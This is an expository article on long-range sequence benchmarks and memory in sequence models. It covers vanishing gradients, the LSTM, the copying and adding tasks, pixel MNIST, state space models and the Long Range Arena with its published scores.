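# Long-range sequence benchmarks and what they show about memory in sequence models

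## What long-range dependency and memory mean in a sequence model

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes its input as an ordered list, such as the words of a document, the samples of a sound recording or the pixels of an image read row by row. Each element of the list is called a token. A token may be a word piece, a single byte of text, a pixel or an arbitrary symbol, depending on how the designer divides the input. Long-range sequence benchmarks are sets of tasks that test whether such a model can use information from far back in its input. The best known is *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020).

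Training and evaluating every new model architecture at full scale is expensive and slow, so designers want cheaper tests of memory. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 language models to compare designs, and proposed small artificial tasks that need only minutes of training as a first filter.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the model's answers on a set of labelled examples closer to the correct ones. The size and direction of each change come from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. Training accuracy is the share of these examples that the model gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right on examples not used in training.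 Benchmark scores are normally test accuracies, and they mean little without the score for guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally common answers and 10% when there are ten.

### How attention and recurrence reach the past

Most current language models are Transformers, which use attention to reach earlier tokens. In the original Transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the model computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query, entry by entry, by the key of every token in the sequence and adds up the products for each key, which gives one score per pair. It divides the scores by a constant and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of all the values. A token 10,000 places back enters this average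 in the same way as an adjacent token. Without an added position signal, the operation would not take the order of the tokens into account.

Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the number of scores grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 4,000 has sixteen million. When Tay and colleagues ran a standard Transformer at these two lengths, peak memory per device rose from 0.85 to 9.48 gigabytes and speed fell from 8.1 to 1.4 steps per second. Newer software avoids holding the whole table of scores in memory at once, but it still computes every score.

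A recurrent model reads tokens in order and carries forward only a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at every step. It can't look back at earlier tokens, so the state must hold anything from them that the model will need later. Because the state stays the same size, the computation per token is constant, and the total grows only in proportion to the sequence length.

Papers define "state" and "memory" differently. The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) classes Transformers as stateless because they build no running summary and need access to the whole sequence. Poli and colleagues prefer to treat a Transformer's stored keys and values as a state that grows with the input. "Memory" is used even more loosely. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class what attention stores as short-term memory, because it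 is exact but soon becomes too big to keep, and the recurrent state as long-term memory, because a compressed summary can span a very long input. Long-range benchmarks concern both kinds of memory, which hold information from the current input, and not the general knowledge that training has fixed in the model's weights.

### Length, distance, amount and updates

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) defined a task as having long-term dependencies if the correct output at one time depends on an input from a much earlier time. *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining* (2019) repeats this definition, which is based only on distance. Tests called "long-range" also differ in other ways, and a model may handle one demand but fail at another.

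Sequence length is the number of tokens in the input, so it depends partly on how the input is divided into tokens. A film review of 4,000 bytes is a sequence of 4,000 tokens if each byte is a token, and of roughly 700 if each word is. Tay and colleagues fed reviews to their models byte by byte to simulate a longer input. They cut or padded each review to 4,000 tokens, and the padding counts towards that length.

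Dependency length is the distance between the tokens that a model must combine to get the right answer. If a 4,000-byte review expresses its opinion only in the phrase "a complete waste of time" and otherwise retells the plot, the sequence is long but the dependency is short, because the phrase takes up just 24 neighbouring bytes. A model that can't connect bytes more than 30 places apart would still classify the review correctly if it pooled information from all positions before answering. A recurrent model that answers from its final state alone would also have to retain that information until the end of the review. In an input of the same length that consists of a digit, 3,998 blanks and a final symbol requesting the digit, the dependency spans 3,999 places.

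Tasks also differ in how much information the model must keep. Suppose the input lists 200 people, each with a seven-digit telephone number, and ends with the name of one person whose number the model must return. Any of the 200 could be named, so the model must keep all 1,400 digits, or about 4,650 bits at 3.3 bits per digit. Attention keeps the whole list available, whereas a recurrent model has to fit it into its state. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that the number of pairs such models return correctly grows roughly linearly with the size of the state.

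Finally, tasks differ in how many times the model must update what it keeps. For example, suppose a lamp starts off and the input is 4,000 tokens, each either "flip" or "leave". To report the lamp's final state, the model needs to keep only one bit, whether the lamp is on. But any token may change that bit, so missing a single flip makes the final answer wrong, and no single token contains the answer.

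### Decay and vanishing gradients

The simplest recurrent model has one number as its state:

x_k = a x_(k−1) + u_k

Here u_k is the input at step k, x_k is the state after that step, and a is a weight that is the same at every step. If the state starts at zero, the first three states are x_1 = u_1, x_2 = a u_1 + u_2, and x_3 = a² u_1 + a u_2 + u_3. An input from j steps back is therefore multiplied by a^j. The sequence 1, a, a², a³ and so on is the model's kernel, which lists the weight given to an input at each distance. Convolution, which slides the kernel along the input sequence and adds up the weighted inputs at each position, gives the same results as computing the states one by one. State space models are recurrent models with this kind of linear update, but their state holds many numbers and a matrix replaces a.

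The longest task in the Long Range Arena uses images of 128 by 128 pixels, which makes 16,384 tokens. How much of an early input survives over such a distance depends very sharply on a:

| a | Steps until half is left | Left after 100 steps | Left after 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | 0.003% | practically nothing (about 10^−750) |
| 0.999 | about 690 | 90% | about 8 parts in 100 million |
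| 0.9999 | about 6,900 | 99% | about 19% |

Between the last two rows, *a* changes by less than 0.1%, while the amount of the first input that remains changes by a factor of about 2.5 million.

The same arithmetic applies to training. To learn that the first input matters, the model needs a training signal that shows how the final error depends on the state at step one. The training procedure computes this signal by passing the error backwards through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by a. With a = 0.999, the signal has about 8 parts in 100 million of its original strength after 16,384 steps, and the signals from recent tokens swamp it. This is the vanishing gradient problem, and it sustains itself because a model that starts with a = 0.9 gets almost no signal from distant inputs, which it would need to learn a value like 0.9999.

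Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out the conditions for states of many numbers. In a linear model, the signal from distant steps dies away if the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, which corresponds to a, is below 1 in size, and can explode only if it is above 1. With a = 1.001, the signal would grow about 13 million times over 16,384 steps. Many older recurrent networks also pass their state through a squashing function at each step, and the slope of that function multiplies the signal too. The slope of the sigmoid function never exceeds one quarter, so in a one-number network that uses it, the gradient vanishes for any positive recurrent weight below 4.

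An obvious remedy is to start *a* very close to 1. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) tuned the range of starting values for each task. They chose 0.999 to 0.9999 for the 16,384-pixel images and 0.5 to 0.9 for the byte-level film reviews. Even at 0.9, an input loses half its weight within seven steps. The starting range is only an indirect sign of what a finished model retains, because training can change these values and the models stack six recurrent layers. Still, the low range for the reviews is what one would expect if they are long sequences with mostly short dependencies.

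Starting near 1 also causes a problem, which Zucchet and Orvieto (2024) analysed for the same one-number recurrence in *Recurrent neural networks*. The model applies the same a at every step, so when memory is longer, the effect of a small change in a accumulates in the state over more steps. For inputs that are unrelated to one another, the mean square of the state grows as 1/(1 − a²), while the mean square of its sensitivity to a grows as (1 + a²)/(1 − a²)³. Raising a from 0.999 to 0.9999 makes the first ten times larger and the second a thousand times larger. An adjustment to a that was harmless before can then overshoot badly, even though a is still below 1 and gradients have not exploded in the classical sense. Scaling down the inputs helps, and so does expressing a through another parameter that changes it in finer steps as it nears 1.

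Attention has no such chain of multiplications. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the longest path between two tokens is a constant number of steps in an attention layer, while in a recurrent layer it grows in proportion to the sequence length. Vanishing gradients are therefore unlikely to explain why a Transformer does badly on a long-range test.

### Three reasons for failing a test

A model may fail because no setting of its weights would give the right answers, because suitable weights exist but training does not find them, or because training finds weights that work on the training examples but not on new ones. Test accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. High training accuracy with low test accuracy indicates the third, poor generalisation. If both are low, separating the other two explanations requires more evidence, such as a proof that no suitable weights exist, or a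 different training recipe that succeeds with the same architecture.

Orvieto and colleagues encountered two of these failures on the 16,384-pixel task before their model succeeded. In their first version, training and test accuracy both stayed at chance. After they rescaled the inputs to the state, training accuracy rose but test accuracy stayed at chance. They then changed the starting weights. Each component of the state oscillates as it decays, and the new weights made these oscillations slow at the start of training, so that the components picked up broad patterns in the image rather than rapid local ones. The finished model classified 94.2% of the test images correctly. Neither change enlarged the set of functions that the model can represent, so the early failures were failures of training and generalisation.

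The slow oscillations changed the model's inductive bias, which is the tendency built into its design to learn some rules rather than others. Many rules can fit a limited set of training examples, and the inductive bias influences which one the model learns. A decaying kernel also builds in a bias, because for any a between 0 and 1 it gives nearby tokens more weight than distant ones, and the weight changes smoothly with distance. Plain attention has no comparable bias and has to learn from examples which distances matter.

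Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, blame this lack for the Transformer's poor results on the Long Range Arena. To show that Transformers can represent the solutions, they trained large ones on data that included the normally held-out validation examples, and reached nearly 100% accuracy on those examples. This is limited evidence, because a large model can memorise answers without representing the rule behind them. They gave stronger evidence by proving that a single attention layer, given enough heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) and a large enough hidden dimension, can reproduce any state space layer. A Transformer can therefore, in principle, compute anything such a layer can, but it remains an open question whether it will learn to do so from a modest number of training examples.

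For recurrent models, these causes can occur together. A model whose state has too few bits to store the telephone list will fail however well it is trained. *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that when the data has long memory, a linear recurrent network needs exponentially many units to approximate the target, and training also slows down exponentially. Mamba, a more recent state space model whose update depends on the current token, also has trouble with long-range tasks. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) similarly attributes this to limited expressiveness, an unsuitable inductive bias and unstable training, with a separate theorem for each.

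## Early tests of whether a network can carry a signal across many steps

From the 1990s onwards, researchers studied dependency length on its own by inventing small artificial tasks. In these tasks, a few tokens near the start determine an answer that the network must give much later, and most of the tokens in between are filler. The experimenter can lengthen the filler until the network fails.

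### Storing one bit

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, set three requirements for a network that learns to store information. It must hold the information for any length of time, irrelevant inputs must not disturb it, and training must succeed in a reasonable time. The smallest network that can meet the first two is a single recurrent unit:

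x_t = tanh(w x_(t−1) + h_t)

Here h_t is the input, and tanh keeps the state between −1 and 1. If w is greater than 1 and the inputs stop, the state settles at one of two stable values, one positive and one negative, so its sign stores one bit. A strong input over a few steps sets the sign, and later inputs below a certain size can't flip it, however long they continue.

The same stability makes the unit hard to train. A state that returns to its stable value after a small disturbance also loses the effect of any small earlier change, and gradient training relies on measuring such effects. Bengio and colleagues proved that once a network holds information in this noise-resistant way, the gradient with respect to earlier states shrinks towards zero as the delay grows. Setting a = 1 in the linear one-number recurrence avoids the decay, but then all the noise stays in the state too.

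Even on sequences of 20 steps, gradient training of the single unit rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or w started small. Bengio and colleagues also compared six training methods on this "latch" problem and two others. In the two-sequence problem, the first few values decide which of two classes a sequence belongs to. In the parity problem, a version of the lamp example, the network outputs whether the number of 1s is odd. Simulated annealing, a search that tries random changes to the weights, did well on all three but took about ten times as long as the other methods.

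These tasks turned out to be poor tests of whether a training method can bridge a delay, because random guessing can solve them. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber repeatedly gave a small network random weights until it correctly classified 100 training sequences of 500 to 600 steps. This took 718 attempts on average for the two-sequence problem and about 2,900 for parity, and the resulting networks also classified every test sequence correctly. Other input encodings or kinds of noise might have made guessing less successful. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wanted tasks for which suitable weights are rare and every training example has a long delay, so that the network can't learn the rule from short cases.

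### The LSTM

Their own network, the LSTM, replaces plain recurrent units with memory cells. As Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, defined it, the internal state s of a cell follows

s_t = s_(t−1) + i_t g_t

where g_t is the squashed input to the cell and i_t, the input gate, is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. The old state has a weight of exactly 1, so neither the stored value nor the training signal decays inside the cell. When the input gate is near 0, the cell ignores the current token. An output gate similarly controls how much of the stored value reaches the rest of the network.

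Without gates, one fixed input weight would have to admit the important token and block the filler, so training would push it in opposite directions. The gates resolve this conflict because they depend on the current token and on what the network already holds. Later versions added a forget gate, which multiplies s_(t−1) by a number between 0 and 1 so that the cell can also discard its contents.

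On a task in which the first symbol determines the last, plain recurrent networks succeeded in at most 78% of runs with a delay of four steps and in none with a delay of ten. The LSTM succeeded in every run with a delay of 100. In a harder task, the network receives either x or y near the start, followed by at least 1,000 random filler symbols. It must output that letter after a trigger symbol, which arrives at a varying time. The LSTM needed about 49,000 training sequences when there were 1,000 different filler symbols. With only 50 different symbols it needed 203,000, because each one recurred more often and disturbed the weights more.

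### The adding problem

In the adding problem, each token pairs a random value with a marker. Exactly two tokens have a marker of 1, and the network must output the sum of their values at the end of the sequence. In the 1997 version, the values lie between −1 and 1 and both marked tokens fall in roughly the first half, so the delay before the output is at least half the sequence length T. An LSTM with 93 weights solved the problem at T = 100 after 74,000 training sequences and at T = 1,000 after 853,000. At both lengths it made about one error in 2,560 test sequences.

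The test suits the LSTM because its memory cell adds up its inputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledged this and had the network compute products instead of sums. At T = 100, the LSTM needed about 1.27 million training sequences and still got 14 of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

Later papers draw the values uniformly from 0 to 1. Each value has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so the sum has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1/6. A network that always answers 1 therefore has a mean squared error of 1/6, or about 0.167. A network that retains only one of the two values can add 1/2 for the other and reduce the error to 1/12, or about 0.083. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2015) reports that an LSTM tested at T = 750 gave answers that had a correlation of 0.991 with the first marked value, which suggests that it had stored that value and ignored the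 second.

Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, tried to get the same benefit without gates. Their network, the IRNN, replaces negative values with zero and starts training with recurrent weights that copy the old state unchanged (a = 1). It learned the adding problem about as well as the LSTM up to T = 400, where both had some difficulty. Ordinary tanh networks failed at T = 200 and above with every setting tried. However, Arjovsky and colleagues could not get the IRNN below the guessing error at any length they tried, starting from 100. They attributed the disagreement to their much higher learning rate, and noted that Le and colleagues' networks needed over a million training steps before they began to learn.

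Retaining information for many steps can also hurt performance. Speech recognition depends mostly on recent input, and neighbouring sound frames resemble each other. Le and colleagues found that on this task, a network whose initial weights copied its full state from one step to the next trained slowly and gave worse results. Scaling those initial weights down to 0.01 worked much better.

### Images read one pixel at a time

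Le and colleagues also turned MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, into a memory test. The network receives the 784 pixels one at a time, row by row, and classifies the digit after the last pixel. The IRNN reached 97% accuracy and the LSTM 66%.

In the permuted version, the experimenter applies the same random shuffle to the pixels of every image. Horizontally adjacent pixels are normally one step apart and vertically adjacent ones 28 steps apart. After the shuffle, adjacent pixels are about 260 steps apart on average. The network can no longer detect a pen stroke from a short run of tokens and has to combine evidence from across the sequence.

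The same paper gives an early indication that such a score may predict little about performance on other tasks. The IRNN scored 31 percentage points higher than the LSTM on pixels, but it did slightly worse on a large language modelling task. There, a four-layer IRNN reached a perplexity of 69.4 and an LSTM with a similar number of weights reached 68.8. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

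### Copying and unitary networks

In the copying problem, a network must reproduce a sequence of symbols exactly. In the version that Arjovsky and colleagues used, the input is ten symbols drawn at random from an alphabet of eight, then T − 1 blanks, a delimiter and ten more blanks, for a total of T + 20 tokens. The correct output is T + 10 blanks followed by the ten symbols in their original order.

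The score is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over all T + 20 positions, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model without memory can still predict every blank with certainty, so the blanks add nothing to the sum. For each of the last ten positions it can only give each symbol a probability of 1/8, which adds ln 8, so its score is 10 ln 8 / (T + 20). This is 0.173 at T = 100 and 0.020 at T = 1,000. A loss of 0.02 at T = 1,000 therefore means that the model has remembered nothing, even though it is close to the perfect score of zero.

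Arjovsky and colleagues designed a recurrent network for such tasks, in which the matrix that updates the state is always unitary. A unitary matrix extends the idea of a rotation to complex numbers. It can change the state's direction but not its length, and its eigenvalues all have absolute value 1, so multiplying by it repeatedly neither shrinks nor enlarges the state. To keep the matrix unitary during training, they built it by multiplying simpler unitary matrices, such as reflections, a fixed permutation and Fourier transforms.

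The unitary network solved the copying task at delays of 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps, while an LSTM with a similar number of weights beat the memoryless baseline only at 100. The two performed similarly on the adding problem. On pixel MNIST, the LSTM was more accurate when the pixels were in their normal order (98.2% against 95.1%) but less accurate when they were permuted (88% against 91.4%).

Other groups soon lengthened the delay. *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) tested copying at 1,000 and 2,000 steps with a method that can reach every unitary matrix. *Tunable Efficient Unitary Neural Networks (EUNN) and their application to RNNs* (2016) found that networks limited to a smaller set of these matrices learned the task faster at 1,000 steps, and concluded that the task does not require access to all of them. At any delay, the network has to remember only 30 bits,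 because the sequence to be copied is ten symbols from an alphabet of eight.

### Solving copying by timing alone

In the copying problem, a model must output each symbol exactly T + 10 steps after it arrives. It can get every position right by always outputting the token from T + 10 steps earlier, or a blank if the sequence had not begun by then. It doesn't need to recognise the delimiter or tell symbols from blanks. A convolution can do this with a kernel that is 1 at a distance of T + 10 and 0 everywhere else.

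*Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (2016) gives explicit weights with which a recurrent network solves the copying task, and notes that they work only if the output position is fixed. A matrix V multiplies the state at every step, so the output weights have to match a particular power of V. If the delimiter can arrive at any time, the required power changes from one sequence to the next. The paper reports no known solution to that variant using a plain recurrent network whose size stays bounded as T grows. A network with multiplicative connections could solve it by using extra state to keep track of the power.

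A model that succeeds at fixed-delay copying can retain information, but may not be able to select what to retain. The 1997 task with the trigger symbol required more selection, because the network had to store one letter, ignore varied filler and answer when the trigger appeared. The adding problem also requires some selection because the marked positions change, although the markers identify which values matter. Selective copying, a later variant, places the symbols at random among the blanks.

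Both older tests remain in use. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) compared a plain recurrent network, an orthogonal one (the real-number counterpart of a unitary network) and one built around a shift operation. Only the shift network solved the adding problem at sequence lengths of 100 and 250.

### Convolutions against recurrent networks

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, compared a convolutional network, the TCN, with recurrent networks on tests that had been used to benchmark recurrent networks. Each layer of a TCN combines a few earlier positions at a regular spacing, and the spacing doubles from layer to layer. In a plain stack with three weights per kernel, the first layer reaches 2 steps back, the second another 4 and the third another 8, so ten layers reach 2,046 steps.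 The gradient passes through the layers rather than every time step, which avoids the long chain of multiplications.

The comparison also included the GRU, a gated recurrent network similar to the LSTM. Within each test, the models had about the same number of weights:

| Test | No memory | Plain recurrent | LSTM | GRU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, T = 600 (error) | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 |
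| Copying, T = 1,000 (loss) | 0.0204 | 0.0202 | 0.0204 | 0.0197 | 0.00004 |
| Pixel MNIST (accuracy) | about 10% | 21.5% | 87.2% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Permuted MNIST (accuracy) | about 10% | 25.3% | 85.7% | 87.3% | 97.2% |

On the copying task, all three recurrent networks did little or no better than a model without memory. In a separate experiment with smaller models, Bai and colleagues measured accuracy only on the ten symbols to be recalled, where random guessing would score 12.5%. The LSTM's accuracy fell below 20% before the delay reached 50 steps, and the GRU's did so before the delay reached 200. The TCN stayed at 100% at every delay tested.

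Bai and colleagues concluded that the TCN has a longer memory than recurrent networks. That is correct if memory means access to distant input. But they chose the TCN's depth and kernel size so that it could reach far enough back for each task, and it has to keep the raw input over that whole span, whereas a recurrent network keeps only a fixed-size state. Copying also has a fixed delay, so a fixed kernel can solve it exactly.

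The results on real text were less uniform. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, a carefully tuned LSTM did best, with a word-level perplexity of 78.9, against 88.7 for the TCN and 92.5 for the GRU. The LSTM had barely done better than guessing on the adding problem, which the other two solved. On the much larger WikiText-103, the TCN did better, with a perplexity of 45.2, against 48.4 for an LSTM from earlier work.

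### Why the digit tests stopped separating models

The LSTM's accuracy on plain pixel MNIST was 66% in the experiments of Le and colleagues, 87.2% in those of Bai and colleagues and 98.2% in those of Arjovsky and colleagues. The last two used networks of similar size, so much of the difference probably comes from training. By 2021, when Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, collected published scores to compare with their state space model S4, the best LSTM result had almost caught up with the TCN:

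| Model | Pixel MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Sequential CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.9% | 95.1% | 63.0% |
| Transformer | 98.9% | 97.9% | 62.2% |
| HiPPO-RNN | 98.9% | 98.3% | 61.1% |
| TCN | 99.0% | 97.2% | – |
| S4 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 91.1% |

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the LSTM misclassified about 110 and S4 about 37. The LSTM and the Transformer score the same on the plain version, although they access earlier pixels very differently. On the permuted version, the LSTM and S4 are still 3.6 points apart, but most of the newer models are within about two points of one another.

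Sequential CIFAR-10 leaves more room for improvement. The model reads a 32-by-32 colour photograph as a sequence of 1,024 pixels and assigns it to one of ten classes, such as aeroplanes or cats. S4 scores 28 points higher than the LSTM on this task. The ranking of the other models also changes. The HiPPO-RNN, a recurrent network designed to summarise its input history, scores three points higher than the LSTM on permuted digits but two points lower on the photographs.

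Retention alone is unlikely to explain differences in accuracy on these tests. Gu and colleagues trained small state space models on sequential CIFAR-10 from several kinds of starting weights. All of them classified every training image correctly, but their accuracies on held-out images differed by more than 15 percentage points. The weaker models had carried enough information to the end of the sequence to fit the training set, but what they learned generalised less well to new images.

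## What the Long Range Arena contains and how models first scored

The copying and pixel tests came out of research on recurrent networks, which had difficulty retaining a signal. Transformers don't have that difficulty, but attention compares every pair of tokens, so long inputs require a lot of computation. By 2020 many groups had proposed efficient Transformers, which reduce the computation attention needs, and often reported accuracy close to the original Transformer's. Tay and colleagues built the Long Range Arena to compare these models on long inputs.

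### Why the models needed a common test

Researchers tested each new efficient Transformer on a different set of tasks, so nobody could tell which was better. They also often chose tasks without considering whether those tasks required distant information. Language modelling was a common choice, but neighbouring words are usually the strongest clue to the next word. In earlier work that Tay and colleagues cite, an LSTM language model with added attention rarely attended to anything more than seven words back. Question answering over whole documents or books has long inputs, but the successful systems combined several components and depended on pretraining.

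Pretraining also made comparisons harder to interpret. If a pretrained model with a new kind of attention beats an older model trained only on the task, the gain may come from the new attention or from the extra data. Tay and colleagues therefore excluded pretraining, which also reduced the computation needed to run the benchmark.

"Long Range Arena" sets six aims for the benchmark. Every efficient Transformer should be able to run the tasks, which ruled out generating text token by token, because some of them can't do that. The set-up should be simple, with no pretraining or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples). The tasks should be hard for current models, have long inputs, and test different abilities, such as handling nested or spatial structure. Researchers without an industrial computing budget should be able to run them.

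A model trained from scratch must use the labelled examples to learn both the task and all the background knowledge the task requires, such as which bytes form a word or which pixels are neighbours. A low score can therefore mean that the model learned too little from the data, even if it could access distant tokens.

### The six tasks

| Task | Input | Answer | Tokens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
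| ListOps | Nested operations on digits | A digit | Up to 2,000 | 10% |
| Text | Film review, as bytes | Positive or negative | Up to 4,000 | 50% |
| Retrieval | Two scientific papers, as bytes | Whether a citation links them | 4,000 each | 50% |
| Image | Grey photograph, as pixels | One of ten classes | 1,024 | 10% |
| Pathfinder | Drawing of dashed paths, as pixels | Whether a path joins two circles | 1,024 | 50% |
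| Path-X | The same at higher resolution | Whether a path joins two circles | 16,384 | 50% |

**ListOps.** Each input is an expression in which an operator comes first and a closing bracket ends its list. The operators take the largest value (MAX), the smallest (MIN), the median (MEDIAN) or the last digit of the sum (SUM_MOD). Here is a short example:

[SUM_MOD 7 [MAX 4 [MIN 8 6 ] 3 ] 9 [MEDIAN 2 5 1 ] ]

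The innermost list gives MIN(8, 6) = 6. The list around it becomes MAX(4, 6, 3) = 6, and the last inner list gives MEDIAN(2, 5, 1) = 2. The outer operation adds 7 + 6 + 9 + 2 = 24 and keeps the last digit, so the answer is 4. If the first token were MAX, the answer would be 9, so that token determines how to combine values that arrive much later, up to the final bracket.

A model that reads this expression from left to right has three unfinished operations when it reaches the 6: a sum that is 7 so far, a maximum of 4 and a minimum of 8. *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) pointed out that the amount to remember grows with the depth of nesting, so a state of fixed size must eventually run out of room. Nangia and Bowman designed the original, shorter task to test whether models could discover the nested structure on their own. A network given the correct structure in its input scored 98.7%,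 while the best LSTM scored 74.4%. However, an LSTM with one-eighth of the hidden size reached 73.3%, so lack of room was probably not the main obstacle at that length.

**Text.** The reviews come from IMDb, a film website. The model receives them as bytes and has to learn to combine the bytes into words and phrases. Tay and colleagues note that models without pretraining reach accuracies in the high 80s when the tokens are words and in the mid-60s when they are characters. Using characters makes the input longer but also removes the word boundaries, so length alone can't explain the drop of about 20 points. Tay and colleagues trained each model at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 bytes and reported the best result, so the published scores do not necessarily come from the longest inputs.

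In the retrieval task, the model turns each paper into one list of numbers, using the same weights for both. A small classifier then takes the two lists, along with their entry-by-entry product and difference, and predicts whether a citation links the papers. Tay and colleagues prevented tokens in one paper from attending to tokens in the other to test how well a model compresses a long document. They give the total length as 8,000 tokens, but no attention operation spans more than 4,000.

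The **Image** task is the sequential CIFAR-10 test with grey photographs instead of colour ones. Each of the 256 levels of brightness is a separate symbol, so the model must also learn that level 100 is close to level 101.

Each Pathfinder drawing contains two circles and several dashed paths. In half of the drawings a path joins the circles, and the other paths are distractions. To tell whether the circles are joined, the model has to follow a path from one end to the other. Earlier work found that clutter and variation in the path's shape make this hard even for convolutional networks designed for images. Path-X uses drawings of 128 by 128 pixels instead of 32 by 32, so the sequence is 16 times as long and vertically adjacent pixels are 128 tokens apart instead of 32.

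### Required attention span

To check that the tasks needed distant information, Tay and colleagues measured what they called the required attention span. Suppose a trained Transformer is updating the token at position i, and gives weight w_ij to the token at position j. The span for that token is

span_i = Σ_j w_ij |i − j|

where the weights add up to 1. If half of the weight goes to a token 10 places away and half to one 1,000 places away, the span is 505. Tay and colleagues averaged this distance over all attention modules in their best standard Transformer for each task, using 1,000 random validation examples. They found rather high values for all the tasks and treated the span as an indication of difficulty.

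The word "required" is too strong, because the measure describes how far one trained model attended. In a footnote, Tay and colleagues acknowledge that a better model might need only shorter ranges. A model can even have a high span without having learned which tokens matter. If it gives every token the same weight, the average distance is about a third of the sequence length, or 341 tokens for the 1,024-pixel images and 1,333 for a 4,000-byte review. Later experiments tested the need for distance directly by limiting how far a model could reach, and small windows were often enough.

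### The first scores

The first comparison covered a standard Transformer and ten cheaper alternatives:

- Local Attention lets a token attend only within its own block.
- Sparse Transformer, Longformer and BigBird compute scores for selected pairs of tokens, including some distant ones.
- Reformer groups similar tokens and compares them within each group, while Sinkhorn Transformer learns which blocks to bring together.
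- Linformer compresses the keys and values into a shorter list.
- Linear Transformer and Performer summarise the keys and values once and reuse the summary for every query.
- Synthesizer learns attention weights without comparing queries with keys.

The table ranks the models by their average test accuracy, in per cent, on the five tasks other than Path-X, which none of them learned. The scores for single tasks are rounded to one decimal place:

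| Model | Average | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Image | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBird | 55.01 | 36.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 | 40.8 | 74.9 |
| Transformer | 54.39 | 36.4 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 71.4 |
| Longformer | 53.46 | 35.6 | 62.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
| Synthesizer | 52.88 | 37.0 | 61.7 | 54.7 | 41.6 | 69.5 |
| Performer | 51.41 | 18.0 | 65.4 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 77.1 |
| Sinkhorn Transformer | 51.39 | 33.7 | 61.2 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 67.5 |
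| Linformer | 51.36 | 35.7 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 38.6 | 76.3 |
| Sparse Transformer | 51.24 | 17.1 | 63.6 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 71.7 |
| Reformer | 50.67 | 37.3 | 56.1 | 53.4 | 38.1 | 68.5 |
| Linear Transformer | 50.55 | 16.1 | 65.9 | 53.1 | 42.3 | 75.3 |
| Local Attention | 46.06 | 15.8 | 53.0 | 53.4 | 41.5 | 66.6 |
| Chance | 34 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

BigBird had the highest average score, though it did not come first on any single task. It was the only alternative to beat the standard Transformer on average, by 0.62 points. All of these scores were low. On Retrieval, for example, the best model scored less than ten points above guessing.

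On ListOps, seven models scored between 33% and 38% and four scored below 19%. Tay and colleagues suggested that the form of attention in two of those four, Linear Transformer and Performer, is poorly suited to nested data. Those two models scored highest on Text, and Performer also came first on Pathfinder. On Image, Local Attention scored within a percentage point of the standard Transformer, so attending directly to distant pixels brought almost no benefit there.

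No model did better than chance on Path-X, although all of them scored between 66% and 78% on Pathfinder. Tay and colleagues tried training models on Path-X from scratch and starting from models that had already learned Pathfinder, but neither worked. The two tasks are almost identical except for sequence length, so they attributed the failure to length. They kept Path-X in the benchmark as a challenge for future models.

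These results come from limited training and little tuning. The models trained for 5,000 steps on ListOps and Retrieval, for 20,000 on Text, and for 200 passes through the data on Image and Pathfinder. For each task, Tay and colleagues used the same number and size of layers in every model, and they warned that more tuning could change both the best scores and the ranking of the models. Later researchers got much higher scores from Transformers by training them differently.

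### The gap between training and test on Image

On the Image task, the standard Transformer classified 69.45% of its training images correctly but only 42.44% of the test images. The gap was larger for Linformer, which scored 97.23% on the training images and 38.56% on the test images, and for Synthesizer, which scored 97.31% and 41.61%. Like the weaker state space models on sequential CIFAR-10, these two fitted the training set but generalised poorly. Tay and colleagues tried regularisation methods, which are meant to reduce such gaps, but did not close them.

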